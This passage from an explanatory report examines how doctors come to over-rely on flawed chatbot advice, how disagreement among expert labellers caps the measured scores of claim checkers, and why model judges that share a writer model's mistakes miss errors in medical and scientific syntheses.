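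Doctors can also go wrong when they have the evidence in front of them. In a trial in *NEJM AI*, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* explains that the doctors were randomly assigned either error-free advice or advice with serious errors planted in it. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice. Ashoo reports average accuracy of 90% with sound advice and 76% with flawed advice.

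*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which appears to be the preprint of this trial, reports that it took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias means relying too much on a program's advice. All the participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference. The trained doctors were still vulnerable to the bias, but untrained doctors might have done even worse.

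Familiarity with technology may not help either. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that people familiar with technology still gave high credibility to false health information written by AI. Before starting the search for invented references, Topaz, who studies AI in medicine, used a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz checked every citation but missed an invented one that the chatbot had added, which a journal editor noticed.

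Ashoo divides proper checking into three steps. The reader confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the stated information, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from the sources as a whole. The last step can require reading and reweighing the studies, which removes much of the reason for using a model. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well doctors detect a wrong synthesis whose citations are all accurate.

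### When experts disagree about the answer

A checker's score depends on someone's judgment of which claims are wrong. The two people who scored smoothed claims for Singha Roy and colleagues gave the same score only 58% of the time, and doctors often disagreed over the facts in SciConBench. Such disagreement limits the score even a perfect checker could get.

Suppose an expert labels the same 300 claims, 30 of them wrong, and mislabels 10% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. The expert marks 27 of the 30 wrong claims as wrong, but also 27 of the 270 right ones, which makes 54 in all. A perfect checker would flag exactly the 30 wrong claims. The expert's labels would match 27 of those flags, so the checker's measured precision would be 90%. Its measured recall would be only 50%, because it would have flagged 27 of the 54 claims that the expert marked as wrong.

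That error rate is plausible. If two experts each made such mistakes independently, they would agree on 82% of the claims. The doctors in SciConBench agreed 83% of the time on whether an answer covered a fact from the review. Many of a checker's apparent misses may therefore be mistakes by the people who marked the test.

Wu and colleagues report much better agreement in Sci2Pol. Two reviewers examined each of the 850 claims about findings, corrected only three, and agreed completely on the items they accepted. But GPT-o3 had written the claims and proposed the labels, and reviewers may be inclined to accept a proposed answer. The claims were probably also more clear-cut than those in an ordinary synthesis.

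Their example of the brief on carbon removal is harder to label. The team lists profit caps among the policies that Qwen3-8B read into the paper. But the brief by the paper's own authors also mentions profit caps, saying they could reduce inequality and could also lead to too much or too little carbon removal. Qwen3-8B recommended considering them and warned that they could distort markets or discourage investment. Experts could disagree about whether it invented this recommendation or read the paper fairly.

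### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

A model judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model writes 300 claims and 30 are wrong. If the judge misses 20% of the errors, 6 get through. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the writer might miss 60%, letting 18 through.

Different models probably make some of the same errors. All 24 models in the MedEvidence study failed the question about methylphenidate and fatigue in Parkinson's disease. If each model had a 40% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 would fail is less than one in a billion, so their errors were not independent. The models may have learned the same habits from similar training texts, or the question may have been hard for all of them. Either way, asking a second model whether the first was right would not have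 helped.

Spin could also mislead both a writer and a judge. In the study by Yun and colleagues, it swayed every model more than it swayed the experts, so a judge that read the same slanted abstract as the writer would probably accept an exaggerated summary of it.

Choosing a judge from another company may reduce the number of errors that both models miss, but even models with unrelated training can miss the same error if they work from the same damaged or incomplete text. This can happen when the PDF conversion damages a table or a search returns only the abstract. Giving the judge the full paper, converted separately, would help with these errors.

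Model judges can be useful despite shared mistakes. For smoothed claims, judges from three companies ranked three systems in the same order as a human annotator. But a judge can rank systems correctly and still miss errors that all of them make. A test with planted errors may not reveal this weakness, because it measures whether the judge detects mistakes it would not make itself.
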